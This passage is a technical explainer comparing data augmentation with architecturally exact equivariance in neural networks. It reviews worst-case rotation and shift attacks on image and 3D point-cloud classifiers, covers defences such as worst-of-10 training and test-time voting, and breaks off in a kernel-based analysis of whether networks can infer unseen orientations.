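# Where learned rotation and translation invariance fails, and when exact equivariance is needed

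## What separates learned invariance from built-in equivariance?

Many prediction tasks have symmetries, which are changes to the input that either leave the right answer alone or alter it predictably. A photograph of a cup still shows a cup after a quarter-turn, and a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its position or orientation. An ordinary neural network starts training without these symmetries, and engineers have two main ways to add them. The first is augmentation, which means training the network on rotated and shifted copies of the data, with the labels changed to match. This produces learned invariance, which is approximate and not enforced by the architecture. The second is to constrain the architecture so that the output responds correctly to a rotation or shift whatever values the weights take. This is exact equivariance, and it holds for every input, up to rounding error.

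Learned invariance and built-in equivariance often reach similar average accuracy, but their guarantees for a single input are quite different. Most of that difference follows from definitions and a short proof.

### Groups, orbits and the two kinds of symmetry

A symmetry group is a set of transformations in which applying any two in sequence gives a member of the set, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, work with a larger group that combines these rotations with whole-pixel shifts. The rotations of three-dimensional space form an infinite group.

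The orbit of an input x is the set of results from applying every member of the group to x. A photograph of a cup has four pictures in its orbit under quarter-turns, while a blank square has only one.

A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. For example, an image classifier should still label a picture of a cup "cup" when the picture is rotated. Equivariance is the more general property f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where ρ(g) is the change to the output that corresponds to g, usually a matrix. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged.

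*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies networks that predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions. Energy is invariant to rotation, while forces are equivariant, meaning they rotate with the molecule. Translating the molecule changes neither. Suppose an equivariant network predicts a force along the x-axis for some atom. If the molecule makes a quarter-turn about the z-axis, the network predicts a force of the same size along the y-axis. The equivariance error is the distance between a network's prediction for the rotated molecule, f(gx), and its original prediction rotated the same way, ρ(g)f(x). This error doesn't depend on the true force.

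The constraint does harm where the task lacks the symmetry. A handwritten 6 looks much like a 9 after a half-turn, so a digit reader that ignores half-turns can't use the main difference between them. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) considers models that can fit any function that respects the group. An invariant classifier must give the same label to every input in an orbit, so if 70% of the probability on that orbit carries one label and 30% another, the classifier errs at least 30% of the time there.

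Built-in invariance can hurt performance even where the label is invariant. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) points out that coffee mugs mostly appear in photographs with the handle at the side, whereas baseballs appear at any angle. If orientation correlates with the label, an unconstrained model can use it as a clue and an invariant one cannot. What follows assumes that the task does share the symmetry.

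### Average loss and worst-case loss on an orbit

Augmentation is easy to run. At each training step the program picks a small batch of examples, draws a random transformation for each, and updates the weights on the transformed versions. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show what this procedure minimises. Each step follows, up to random noise that averages out, the gradient of

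R_avg(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ L(θ, gxᵢ) dQ(g),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the loss on one example (label included), n is the number of training examples and Q is the uniform distribution over the group. With four quarter-turns the integral is just the mean of four losses. So augmentation minimises the loss averaged over each orbit.

A uniform distribution over a group exists only if the group has finite extent, as rotations do. Shifts of unlimited size have none, so whoever trains the network must pick a range, and the objective doesn't constrain the network beyond that range. The coverage of training is the part of the group it includes. Even within the covered range, a training run draws finitely many transformations, so it includes only a sample of each orbit.

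Robust training replaces the average with the maximum:

R_max(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over g in S of L(θ, gxᵢ).

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, study this objective for a set S of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. An exhaustive search for the maximum at every step would take too much computation. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, approximate the maximum by drawing ten random transformations of each example and training on the one with the highest loss, which makes training roughly six times slower.

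Training on the maximum loss over each transformation set is, in principle, the stronger way to teach invariance. Yang and colleagues prove that if the function class contains every invariant function, every minimiser of this worst-case loss is invariant on the transformation sets. If the label also does not depend on where in its set an image falls, that minimiser sacrifices no performance on untransformed images. But the theorem concerns the minimum over the whole data distribution, and they acknowledge that a network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample may stop far from it.

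That caveat applies to both objectives, and it is the difference between learning a symmetry and building it in. Augmentation leaves the class of possible functions as large as before and rewards the symmetric ones on the training distribution. An architectural constraint removes the non-symmetric functions from the class, so that invariance holds "for any weights, at test time", as *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) puts it. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier proofs that an augmented network is exactly equivariant when averaged over all random initialisations. A single trained network is only approximately equivariant.

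### How weight sharing builds the symmetry in

Take an image of just four pixels, arranged in a square and numbered clockwise. A quarter-turn sends pixel 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. A linear layer with four inputs and four outputs has a weight matrix W of sixteen entries, where W_ij links input j to output i. For the outputs to turn in step with the inputs, the matrix has to satisfy

ρ_out(g) W = W ρ_in(g),

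and for a quarter-turn that means W_ij must equal the entry whose two indices have each moved one place on. The sixteen entries therefore fall into four sets of four, and each set has a single shared value. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) states the general rule: one free parameter for each orbit of matrix entries. Training can put any four numbers into those slots, and the layer will still commute with quarter-turns.

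Cohen and Welling apply the same idea to convolution, the operation in which a network slides a small filter across an image and records how well it matches at each place. Their layer slides four quarter-turned copies of one filter. Write ψ for the filter, f for the image (in this paragraph only) and g for a combined position and turn. The response at g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

summed over pixels y. Now transform the image by u, so that f(u⁻¹y) replaces f(y). Renaming the pixels in the sum, with uy in place of y, turns it into Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹uy), which is the original response at u⁻¹g. The layer computes the same numbers as before and stores them at new addresses. If a later layer takes the average or the maximum over all addresses, its result does not change at all.

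A network built entirely from equivariant layers is itself equivariant, as Wang, Walters and Yu explain in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020). The usual nonlinearities preserve equivariance because they apply the same function to every number, wherever it is stored. A single layer that isn't equivariant is enough to lose the guarantee, though, and on pixel images cropping and coarse sampling can do that. For signals over a compact group, group convolutions cover every linear equivariant map, a known result restated in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024). Wang, Walters and Yu also note that if the loss respects the symmetry, an equivariant network learns exactly the same thing from an input x and its transformed copy gx, so augmentation with that group adds nothing to its training.

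### Why the error is the same everywhere on an orbit

Let y be the correct output for x, and suppose three things. The network is exactly equivariant. The task shares the symmetry, so the correct output for gx is ρ(g)y. And ρ(g) preserves lengths, as a rotation does. Then the error at gx is

‖f(gx) − ρ(g)y‖ = ‖ρ(g)f(x) − ρ(g)y‖ = ‖ρ(g)(f(x) − y)‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖,

which is the error at x. The first step uses equivariance, the second uses the fact that ρ(g) is linear, and the third uses the preservation of lengths. For a classifier the argument is shorter still: neither the prediction nor the label changes, so the network is right on the whole orbit or wrong on the whole orbit.

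Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves this for networks that predict how a physical scene will change, and notes that no step of the proof uses the weights. An untrained equivariant network therefore already has the property. *LieAugmenter* (2025) gives a version for whole datasets: if the loss does not change when prediction and label undergo the same transformation, an exactly equivariant model has the same expected loss on the original and transformed data, whichever orientations were in the training set.

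Rotations, reflections and permutations all satisfy the condition on lengths, but a change of scale does not. If g doubles the size of the output, it also doubles the error. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) handles such cases by including the stretching factor in the bound.

The condition on exactness is where learned invariance parts company. For any network at all, the triangle inequality gives

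‖f(gx) − ρ(g)y‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − y‖,

so the error at a new orientation is at most the equivariance error plus the error at the old one. An augmented network with a tiny equivariance error would be nearly as good as an exact one. But the bound needs that error to be small at the particular x and g in question. Augmentation pushes down an average over the transformations it samples, and a small average is compatible with a large value somewhere.

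The proof doesn't guarantee a small error. A network that outputs 1 for every input is perfectly invariant but useless, and *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017) uses a constant function of this kind to show how little we can learn about a function from equivariance alone. Wang writes that flatness carries a model's competence across orientations but doesn't create it. On a three-dimensional task, his equivariant model was mediocre at every orientation, with a relative error of about 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

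### Sixteen predictions

Average accuracy can hide all this. For example, two networks are each tested on four images at each of the four quarter-turns, and each gets four of its sixteen predictions wrong.

| Image | Network A is wrong at | Network B is wrong at |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 90° | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° |
| Chair | 180° | never |
| Car | 270° | never |
| Cat | 90° | never |

Random-pose accuracy, the accuracy when the turn is drawn at random, is 12 out of 16 (75%) for both networks. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network gets it right at every turn. Network A gets each image wrong for at least one turn, so its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Network B fails only on the cup, so its worst-case accuracy is still 75%.

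An exactly invariant network cannot behave like A, because each of its rows is either all right or all wrong. If it makes four errors among the sixteen, they must all fall on one image. Its accuracy is therefore the same on upright images, in random poses and in the worst case. An ordinary benchmark, which tests only upright images, would wrongly rank A above B here, with scores of 100% and 75%.

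The two training objectives rate these networks differently. Count an error as a loss of 1. The loss averaged over orbits is 0.25 for both networks, so by that measure augmentation has no reason to prefer B. The worst-case loss is 1 for A and 0.25 for B. (Real training uses smoother losses, which do register how confident a wrong answer was, so one shouldn't read this as a forecast of what augmentation produces.)

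The gap widens with the size of the group. With 100 orientations instead of four, a network that misclassifies each image at exactly one angle has 99% random-pose accuracy but 0% worst-case accuracy. How close trained networks come to this extreme has to be measured, but Engstrom and colleagues found far lower accuracy under the worst rotation and shift than under random ones.

### The dispute

The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3 dropped it, relied on augmentation instead, and still succeeded. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several chemistry models that have since done the same. Equivariant layers are harder to implement and scale, and they constrain a model too much when noise or discretisation makes the symmetry in the data only approximate. The case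 against building symmetry in also draws on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that hand-built structure tends to lose in the long run to general methods with more computation.

Three studies support this view. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) finds that bigger datasets, bigger models and modern training recipes did more to make vision models equivariant than an architectural filter designed for the purpose. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects. Augmentation largely closed the gap in data efficiency with equivariant models once training ran for enough passes over the data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also report that small transformers stayed approximately invariant to rotations, shifts and changes of scale larger than any in their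 training.

The opposing view is that learned symmetry is unreliable away from the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* also supports this view, since its vision models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew on unfamiliar kinds of input. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam et al., 2025) cites earlier work that makes the same point.

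Proponents of equivariance also dispute that scale favours the unconstrained model. Brehmer and colleagues found that the equivariant transformer had the lower loss at every compute budget, by a similar factor each time. But they measured compute in nominal operations, and real training times for the same number of operations could differ by up to tenfold. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who fitted curves to training hours as well, found that equivariant networks' advantage in predicting molecular forces grows with scale. *Zatom-1* (2026), whose main model is not equivariant, reports in an appendix that a rotation-equivariant counterpart learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks.

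Which approach gives the lower average loss for the same data or compute seems to depend on the field. Vadgama and colleagues note that equivariance brought no clear advantage in one particle-physics comparison, and that large unconstrained models have matched or beaten equivariant ones in materials science. Average loss cannot show which approach is more reliable, since Networks A and B have the same average loss but differ in reliability.

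## What happens when an adversary chooses the rotation or shift?

An attack that searches for the worst pose of each image shows how closely a trained network resembles Network A, whose errors were spread thinly over all its images. Engstrom and colleagues published such an attack on image classifiers in 2017 and revised the work in 2019. The accuracies they measured are for networks that are now old, but researchers have since run versions of the attack on much larger models.

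### Three numbers and three searches

The attacker controls an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Most pixels land between grid points, so the program interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. It fills the empty corners with black.

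Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide), and 24 pixels out of 299 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They kept the limits small so that the altered picture would still look much the same to a person.

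Within those limits, the attacker wants the three numbers that give the highest loss. The paper compares three ways of looking for them:

- Gradient search starts from a random choice of the three numbers and takes 200 small steps in whichever direction raises the loss fastest. It requires access to the network's weights.
- Worst-of-k search draws k random transformations and keeps the most damaging one.
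- Grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 transformations per image.

The second and third need only the network's outputs. An exhaustive grid search is feasible because only three numbers vary. An attacker who can change each pixel separately must choose over a quarter of a million numbers for an ImageNet image, too many for any grid to cover.

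The grid only samples a continuous range, so the true worst case could be worse than the one found. The difference seems small. Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on regularised and equivariant networks, tried a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments, and found only minor further losses.

### Random poses and worst poses

The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' results for a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, trained in three ways. Augmentation drew its transformations from the same range the attacker may use, and "worst-of-10" is the robust training that keeps the most damaging of ten draws. The last column adds a vote at test time, explained below. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

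| Dataset and training | Upright | Random pose | Worst on grid | Worst on grid, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 | 56.5 |

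On CIFAR-10, a model trained with augmentation is 90.9% accurate on images in random poses, slightly better than on upright images, but only 58.9% accurate when a grid search picks the worst pose for each image. Testing with random poses therefore misses that the model classifies about three in ten images correctly in a typical pose but incorrectly in some other pose within the training range.

The ImageNet result is worse. Augmentation raised random-pose accuracy by five points but worst-case accuracy by only one and a half, and it lowered accuracy on upright images by ten points. When the attacker could use only shifts, the augmented network did worse than the standard one (45.7% against 60.4%). This may be partly because standard ImageNet training already crops each picture at random, which is a kind of shift augmentation. A network trained without those crops fell to 16.5% accuracy under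 the full grid.

Augmentation nearly closed the gap only on MNIST, where it raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%, compared with 99.4% in random poses. Learned invariance can evidently be good enough on an easy task.

Little of the loss comes from the edges of the training range, where a network has seen examples on one side only. When Engstrom and colleagues widened the augmentation to rotations of 40 degrees and shifts of 13% of the image size, without changing the attack, worst-case accuracy rose by about three points on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Training against tiny adversarial changes to pixel values, a common defence at the time, didn't help much either. It left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 6.0% under the grid, and on MNIST it reduced worst-case accuracy to 1.2%.

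### Why a good average leaves room for a bad pose

For each image i, let pᵢ be the share of the 775 grid poses at which the network is wrong. If the random pose comes from the same grid, the random-pose error is the mean of the pᵢ. The worst-case error is the share of images for which pᵢ is above zero. Since a nonzero pᵢ is at least 1/775,

random-pose error ≤ worst-case error ≤ 775 × random-pose error.

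An average error of 0.13% is therefore enough for every image to have one bad pose. For an exactly invariant network, each pᵢ is either 0 or 1, so the first inequality becomes an equality. For any other network, random-pose accuracy alone gives very little information about where the worst case lies in this wide interval.

The augmented CIFAR-10 network had a random-pose error of 9.1% and a worst-case error of 41.1%. Dividing the first by the second suggests that an image with any bad pose was misclassified at about 22% of poses on average. This estimate is rough because the random poses came from the continuous range rather than the grid, and some images fail at every pose. The same division gives 47% for the augmented ImageNet network. These networks are therefore less extreme than one that misclassifies each image at exactly one angle. Engstrom and colleagues counted the bad poses for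 each image. Most images had only a few, but a significant fraction were misclassified at 20% or more of the grid poses.

The count also shows why augmentation has trouble removing the last failures. Suppose an image has a loss of 1 at eight of the 775 poses and close to 0 at the rest. Augmentation minimises the average loss, and those eight poses add only about 0.01 to the image's average, so a slight improvement on other images can outweigh fixing them. If training draws one random pose of the image in each pass over the data, it also samples a bad one only about once in a hundred passes.

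Worst-of-10 search gives some evidence that augmentation shrinks the bad regions without eliminating them. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, ten random draws per image exposed 82% of the images that the full grid exposed. On the augmented network, they exposed only about half, and the measured accuracy was 79.9%, 21 points higher than under grid search. On ImageNet, ten draws exposed about three-quarters of the images that the full grid exposed, with or without augmentation.

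### Why following the gradient doesn't find the worst pose

Gradient search is the usual tool for attacking networks through small changes to pixel values, and it works reliably for that purpose, but it did badly at finding harmful rotations and shifts. It reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%, while grid search found that the worst-case accuracy was 2.8% or lower. A single random transformation reduced accuracy to 60.9%, slightly lower than 200 steps of gradient search did. On ImageNet, too, gradient search was about as effective as one random transformation.

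Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift to see why. The surface has many peaks, most of them low. A search that only goes uphill stops at the peak nearest its starting point, although a much higher one may lie a few degrees away. On MNIST, the surface has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. In the pixel-value attack, by contrast, earlier work had found that different starting points lead to peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one the search reaches.

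They also marked every angle at which the network misclassified each of 50 random ImageNet pictures. The network may be wrong at one angle, right at the next few and wrong again further on, so the errors aren't confined to angles beyond some threshold. Testing a network only at the largest permitted angle therefore doesn't show whether it is safe at smaller ones.

A robustness claim based on gradient search can be badly wrong for rotations and shifts. The augmented ImageNet network scored 66.1% against that search but 32.9% against the grid. Robust training also can't rely on gradient search, its least computationally demanding source of hard examples, so it has to use random draws.

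### Is cropping to blame?

Rotating or shifting a picture within a fixed frame pushes some of it out of view. An attack that worked by cutting off the part that identifies the object would not test invariance. Engstrom and colleagues checked whether this was happening by adding a black border wide enough that no transformation could remove any of the original picture. They then trained new networks on the bordered images and attacked those.

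The networks still failed when the images weren't cropped. Standard training gave 6.6% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and augmented training gave 63.6% and 28.5%. Lost content can't be the main cause of the failures, because the CIFAR-10 figures are only four or five points better than with cropping and the ImageNet figures are worse. Cropping may account for a little of the damage on CIFAR-10.

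Interpolation could also lower accuracy, because it slightly blurs a rotated image. But it doesn't explain the drop from shifts alone on ImageNet, where the standard network's accuracy on bordered images fell from 73.6% to 28.0%. The grid's five shifts per direction were equally spaced from −24 to 24 pixels, so each was a whole number of pixels and needed no interpolation.

A further experiment shows that part of the networks' learned invariance depended on how the program filled the empty corners of the transformed images. It can fill them with black or with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A CIFAR-10 network augmented with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% when the attacker's images also had black corners, but only 40.6% when they had mirrored ones. Its random-pose accuracy fell by just three or four points in the same test, so the average again did not reflect most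 of the problem. The reverse mismatch also reduced accuracy. Training with both kinds of corner recovered most of the loss.

### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

Under worst-of-10 training, an image with a loss of 1 at a share p of poses and 0 elsewhere has an expected loss of

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which is close to 10p when p is small. The image with eight bad poses now contributes about 0.1 to the objective instead of 0.01. Rare failures thus get nearly ten times the weight, while an image that fails everywhere has the same weight as before.

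This worked better than augmentation in every comparison Engstrom and colleagues made. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by 20 points over augmentation and avoided augmentation's ten-point loss on upright images. They conjecture that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would help further, but each additional draw slows training.

Their other defence applies only at test time. The program makes several copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%. It classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Voting helps because the failures are scattered. If the attacker has found an isolated bad angle, the program still classifies the image correctly at most nearby angles, so the correct label wins the vote.

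Voting added about 11 points to the worst-case accuracy of the augmented networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it can help only where the network classifies most of the neighbouring poses correctly. The standard CIFAR-10 network had never learned to handle the rotated copies, so voting lowered its accuracy on upright images by 12 points. Voting also lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack.

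Voting over random copies of the image doesn't make the classifier invariant either, because the copies centre on whatever pose the attacker supplies. If the attacker turns the image by 30 degrees, some copies end up at 45 degrees, outside the network's training range. Averaging over a complete finite group, such as the four quarter-turns, would remove the dependence on the starting pose, but averaging over a random sample of nearby poses doesn't.

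Combining both defences gave the best results. Worst-of-10 training over the wider range with voting reached 81.5% on CIFAR-10, and the best combination on ImageNet reached 56.5%, up from 31.4%. However, the ImageNet network classified 74.9% of upright images correctly with voting, so an attacker could still cause errors on a further 18% of all images with a modest rotation and shift.

### Rotating 3D point clouds

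Photographs complicate the test because rotating one can push parts of the image out of the frame and usually requires interpolating pixel values. Point clouds avoid both problems. A point cloud lists the 3D coordinates of points on an object's surface, as a laser scanner might record them, and a rotation multiplies each coordinate vector by a matrix.

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked four classifiers then in wide use: PointNet, PointNet++, DG-CNN and RS-CNN. An isometry is a transformation that preserves distances, such as a rotation or reflection. Their main attack uses only rotations, each built from three angles, one per coordinate axis.

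The search method is Thompson sampling, a way to learn from experience which options pay off. The program divides the range of each angle into four, which gives 64 boxes of possible rotations. For each box it keeps a probability distribution over the success rate of rotations from that box, starting with no preference. Every attempt goes as follows:

1. The program draws one plausible success rate for each box from that box's distribution.
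2. It picks the box with the highest draw and takes a random rotation from inside it.
3. It rotates the object and checks whether the classifier's label is now wrong.
4. It updates the distribution for that box with the success or failure.

The program picks boxes with a good record more often, but it still sometimes tries uncertain ones. It carries what it learns from one object to the next, and it works without the classifier's weights.

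Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-drawn objects in 40 classes. They allowed at most ten attempts per object and counted only objects that the classifier originally got right. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of these objects for PointNet, 97.3% for DG-CNN, 96.8% for RS-CNN and 95.7% for PointNet++. In one of their examples, PointNet misclassifies a traffic cone after it is rotated.

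These rates look more dramatic than the photograph results, but they mostly reflect a different weakness, the limited range of rotations used in training. The researchers had augmented the four classifiers' training data with rotations about the vertical axis only, whereas the attack could tip an object in any direction. Most of the attacker's rotations were of a kind that training never included. A single attempt, which is not much more than a random rotation, succeeded on 80% to 93% of objects, so a test with random 3D rotations would also have revealed most of this failure.

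The results for small angles are closer to a true worst-case test. When each angle was limited to 22.5 degrees, the attack succeeded against PointNet on 98.2% of objects within 100 attempts. The success rate fell to 69.5% with a limit of 11.25 degrees, 18.0% with 5.6 degrees and 5.5% with 2.8 degrees. PointNet was fairly stable under very slight tilts, but it became unreliable at tilts well below those that would confuse a person.

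A second attack in the paper uses the classifier's gradients and can deform the object as well as rotate it. Its success rate, reported in the abstract, was above 95% within 2.8 degrees. At that range the deformation changed squared lengths by up to 29% for the average object, so the result is little evidence about the effect of rotation alone.

Zhao and colleagues also tried training PointNet on full 3D rotations as a defense. They rotated each training example in all three directions with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. With p between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed at around 90%, but the rotation attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Higher values of p made the attack less successful, but mean accuracy fell to 69.5% when every example was rotated. This suggests that PointNet could not learn the whole rotation group from augmentation without losing much of its accuracy.

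### Later vision models

Most of these networks predate the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. A shift by less than a patch changes the content of all the patches at once, which might make transformers especially fragile. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked transformers with a denser grid of 2,511 rotations and shifts. Transformers with patches 16 pixels wide were about as vulnerable as ResNets of similar size, while those with 32-pixel patches were clearly more vulnerable. Some of these networks were still susceptible after training on 300 million images before being adapted to ImageNet.

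Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, replaced the grid with a search that adapts to each image. The search treats the allowed angles, shifts and scales as a box, tests the loss at the centre and at points on either side, and cuts the box into thirds. It then keeps subdividing the boxes that are still large or look most damaging. It doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't get stuck on the nearest peak in the loss. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%, and ran the search on 18 ImageNet classifiers, five of which appear here.

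| Network | Upright accuracy (%) | Accuracy under the worst transformation found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Large vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| Large BEiT (a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden patches) | 85.6 | 65.6 |

The effect of patch size appears again. Wang and colleagues report that networks with more parameters tended to hold up better, and the two large transformers lost less than their smaller versions. But the trend is loose. Swin, a transformer with over three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, fell to 34.6%. The networks also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Even the best of the 18 networks lost 20 points. Wang and colleagues' tool also gives a lower bound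 on worst-case accuracy, but the bound relies on an estimate of how fast the network's output can change, so it is weaker than a certificate.

Training on much more data helps, but it doesn't remove the difference between random and chosen shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two large models trained on very large image collections, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained on about two billion captioned images. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop window over a larger photograph, and used only pictures in which the object stayed fully in view. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct.

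At the nine-pixel setting, DINOv2 kept its label 95.9% of the time when shifts were random and 84.2% of the time when an adversary chose them. OpenCLIP's rate fell from 90.5% to 65.3%. With a shift of just one pixel, an adversary could change OpenCLIP's label on about 15% of images and DINOv2's on about 7%.

The models' internal representations were less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used each image's representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. An adversarial one-pixel shift changed the picture retrieved for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. This matters because developers use such models mainly to supply representations to other systems. The test is strict, though, because two stored pictures may be almost equally similar to the image, and a negligible change can then switch which one is retrieved.

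The most recent worst-case measurement, in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025), covers only shifts. Michaeli and Soudry trained two sizes of XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, and tested all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Pixels shifted off one side of the image reappeared on the other, so no content was lost. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger network and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller. Both are ordinary ImageNet networks, far smaller than the largest models of their year.

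A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no worst-case tests of rotations on current vision transformers, or of rotations or shifts on vision-language models that answer questions about images. The size of the gap in those systems is therefore an open question, but recent tests with fixed or averaged rotations show that they are far from invariant. *What DINO saw* (2026) measures how well a simple classifier can label the regions of a picture from DINOv2's features. Rotating the input by a quarter-turn, then rotating the features back before scoring, reduced the overlap with the correct regions from 0.76 to 0.46 (where 1 is a perfect match). A wrap-around shift barely changed the overlap.

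*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether multimodal models can tell if one character is a rotated version of another, and averages the results over angles from 10 to 90 degrees. The models almost always rejected pairs that didn't match, but they often failed to recognise a rotated copy as the same character. Commercial models did better than open ones but had the same weakness. Accuracy at the worst angle for each character can't be higher than these averages.

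## Can a network infer orientations it was never shown?

Most of the attacks on photographs used rotations within the range that augmentation had covered, but the point-cloud attack by Zhao and colleagues used tilts that training never included. A network could in principle handle orientations missing from its training data. If that data shows cups, chairs and cars at every angle, it provides evidence that turning an object doesn't change its label, and the network could apply that rule to cats shown only upright.

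In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask whether ordinary networks can infer orientations they were never shown. They compare the problem to that of a child who can turn toys over but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides. The networks they tested mostly could not do this, and they offer a mathematical explanation.

### A digit without its upright pose

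The experiment uses N copies of every handwritten digit in MNIST, rotated by multiples of 360/N degrees. The training data excludes the upright copies of one digit class, say the 5s, but includes the 5s at the other angles and the other nine digits at every angle. A network that had learned that rotation preserves the label would recognise an upright 5.

Perin and Deny trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of fully connected layers), a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer. With eight angles, all three were about as accurate on held-back images in the trained poses as on the training images. They were considerably less accurate on the withheld pose, averaged over ten choices of the withheld digit, even though training included most of the seven other rotated copies of each test image. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data didn't help, so there was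 no sign of grokking, a sudden improvement late in training.

Adding more angles gradually raised all three networks' accuracy on the withheld pose, and with enough angles they classified it correctly. The networks may have learned the rule from the extra examples of rotation, or the task may have become easier because the nearest trained pose was a few degrees away instead of 45. The theory supports the second explanation.

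### From a wide network to a kernel

The argument starts from a known result about very wide networks. When each layer has very many neurons and suitably small weights, training changes each weight so little that the output is almost a linear function of those changes. Gradient descent on squared error then gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to each training input. The architecture determines the similarity function, called the kernel k(x, x′), which stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width.

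Perin and Deny apply this to 2N images, consisting of N poses of an image from class A, labeled +1, and N poses of an image from class B, labeled −1. They list the images alternately (A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on) and write the similarity of every pair into a matrix K, with K_ij = k(x_i, x_j).

The symmetry gives this matrix a simple pattern. For an MLP and images of equal overall brightness (vectors of equal length), the kernel depends only on the dot product of the two images. If R is the matrix that turns an image by one step, then

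(Rⁱx) · (Rʲx) = x · Rʲ⁻ⁱx,

because a rotation preserves dot products. The similarity of two poses of the same image therefore depends only on how many steps apart they are. Suppose also that the two orbits have the same spacing and interleave evenly, so that each pose of A is equally similar to the poses of B on either side of it. Then the whole matrix has the pattern: each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is circulant.

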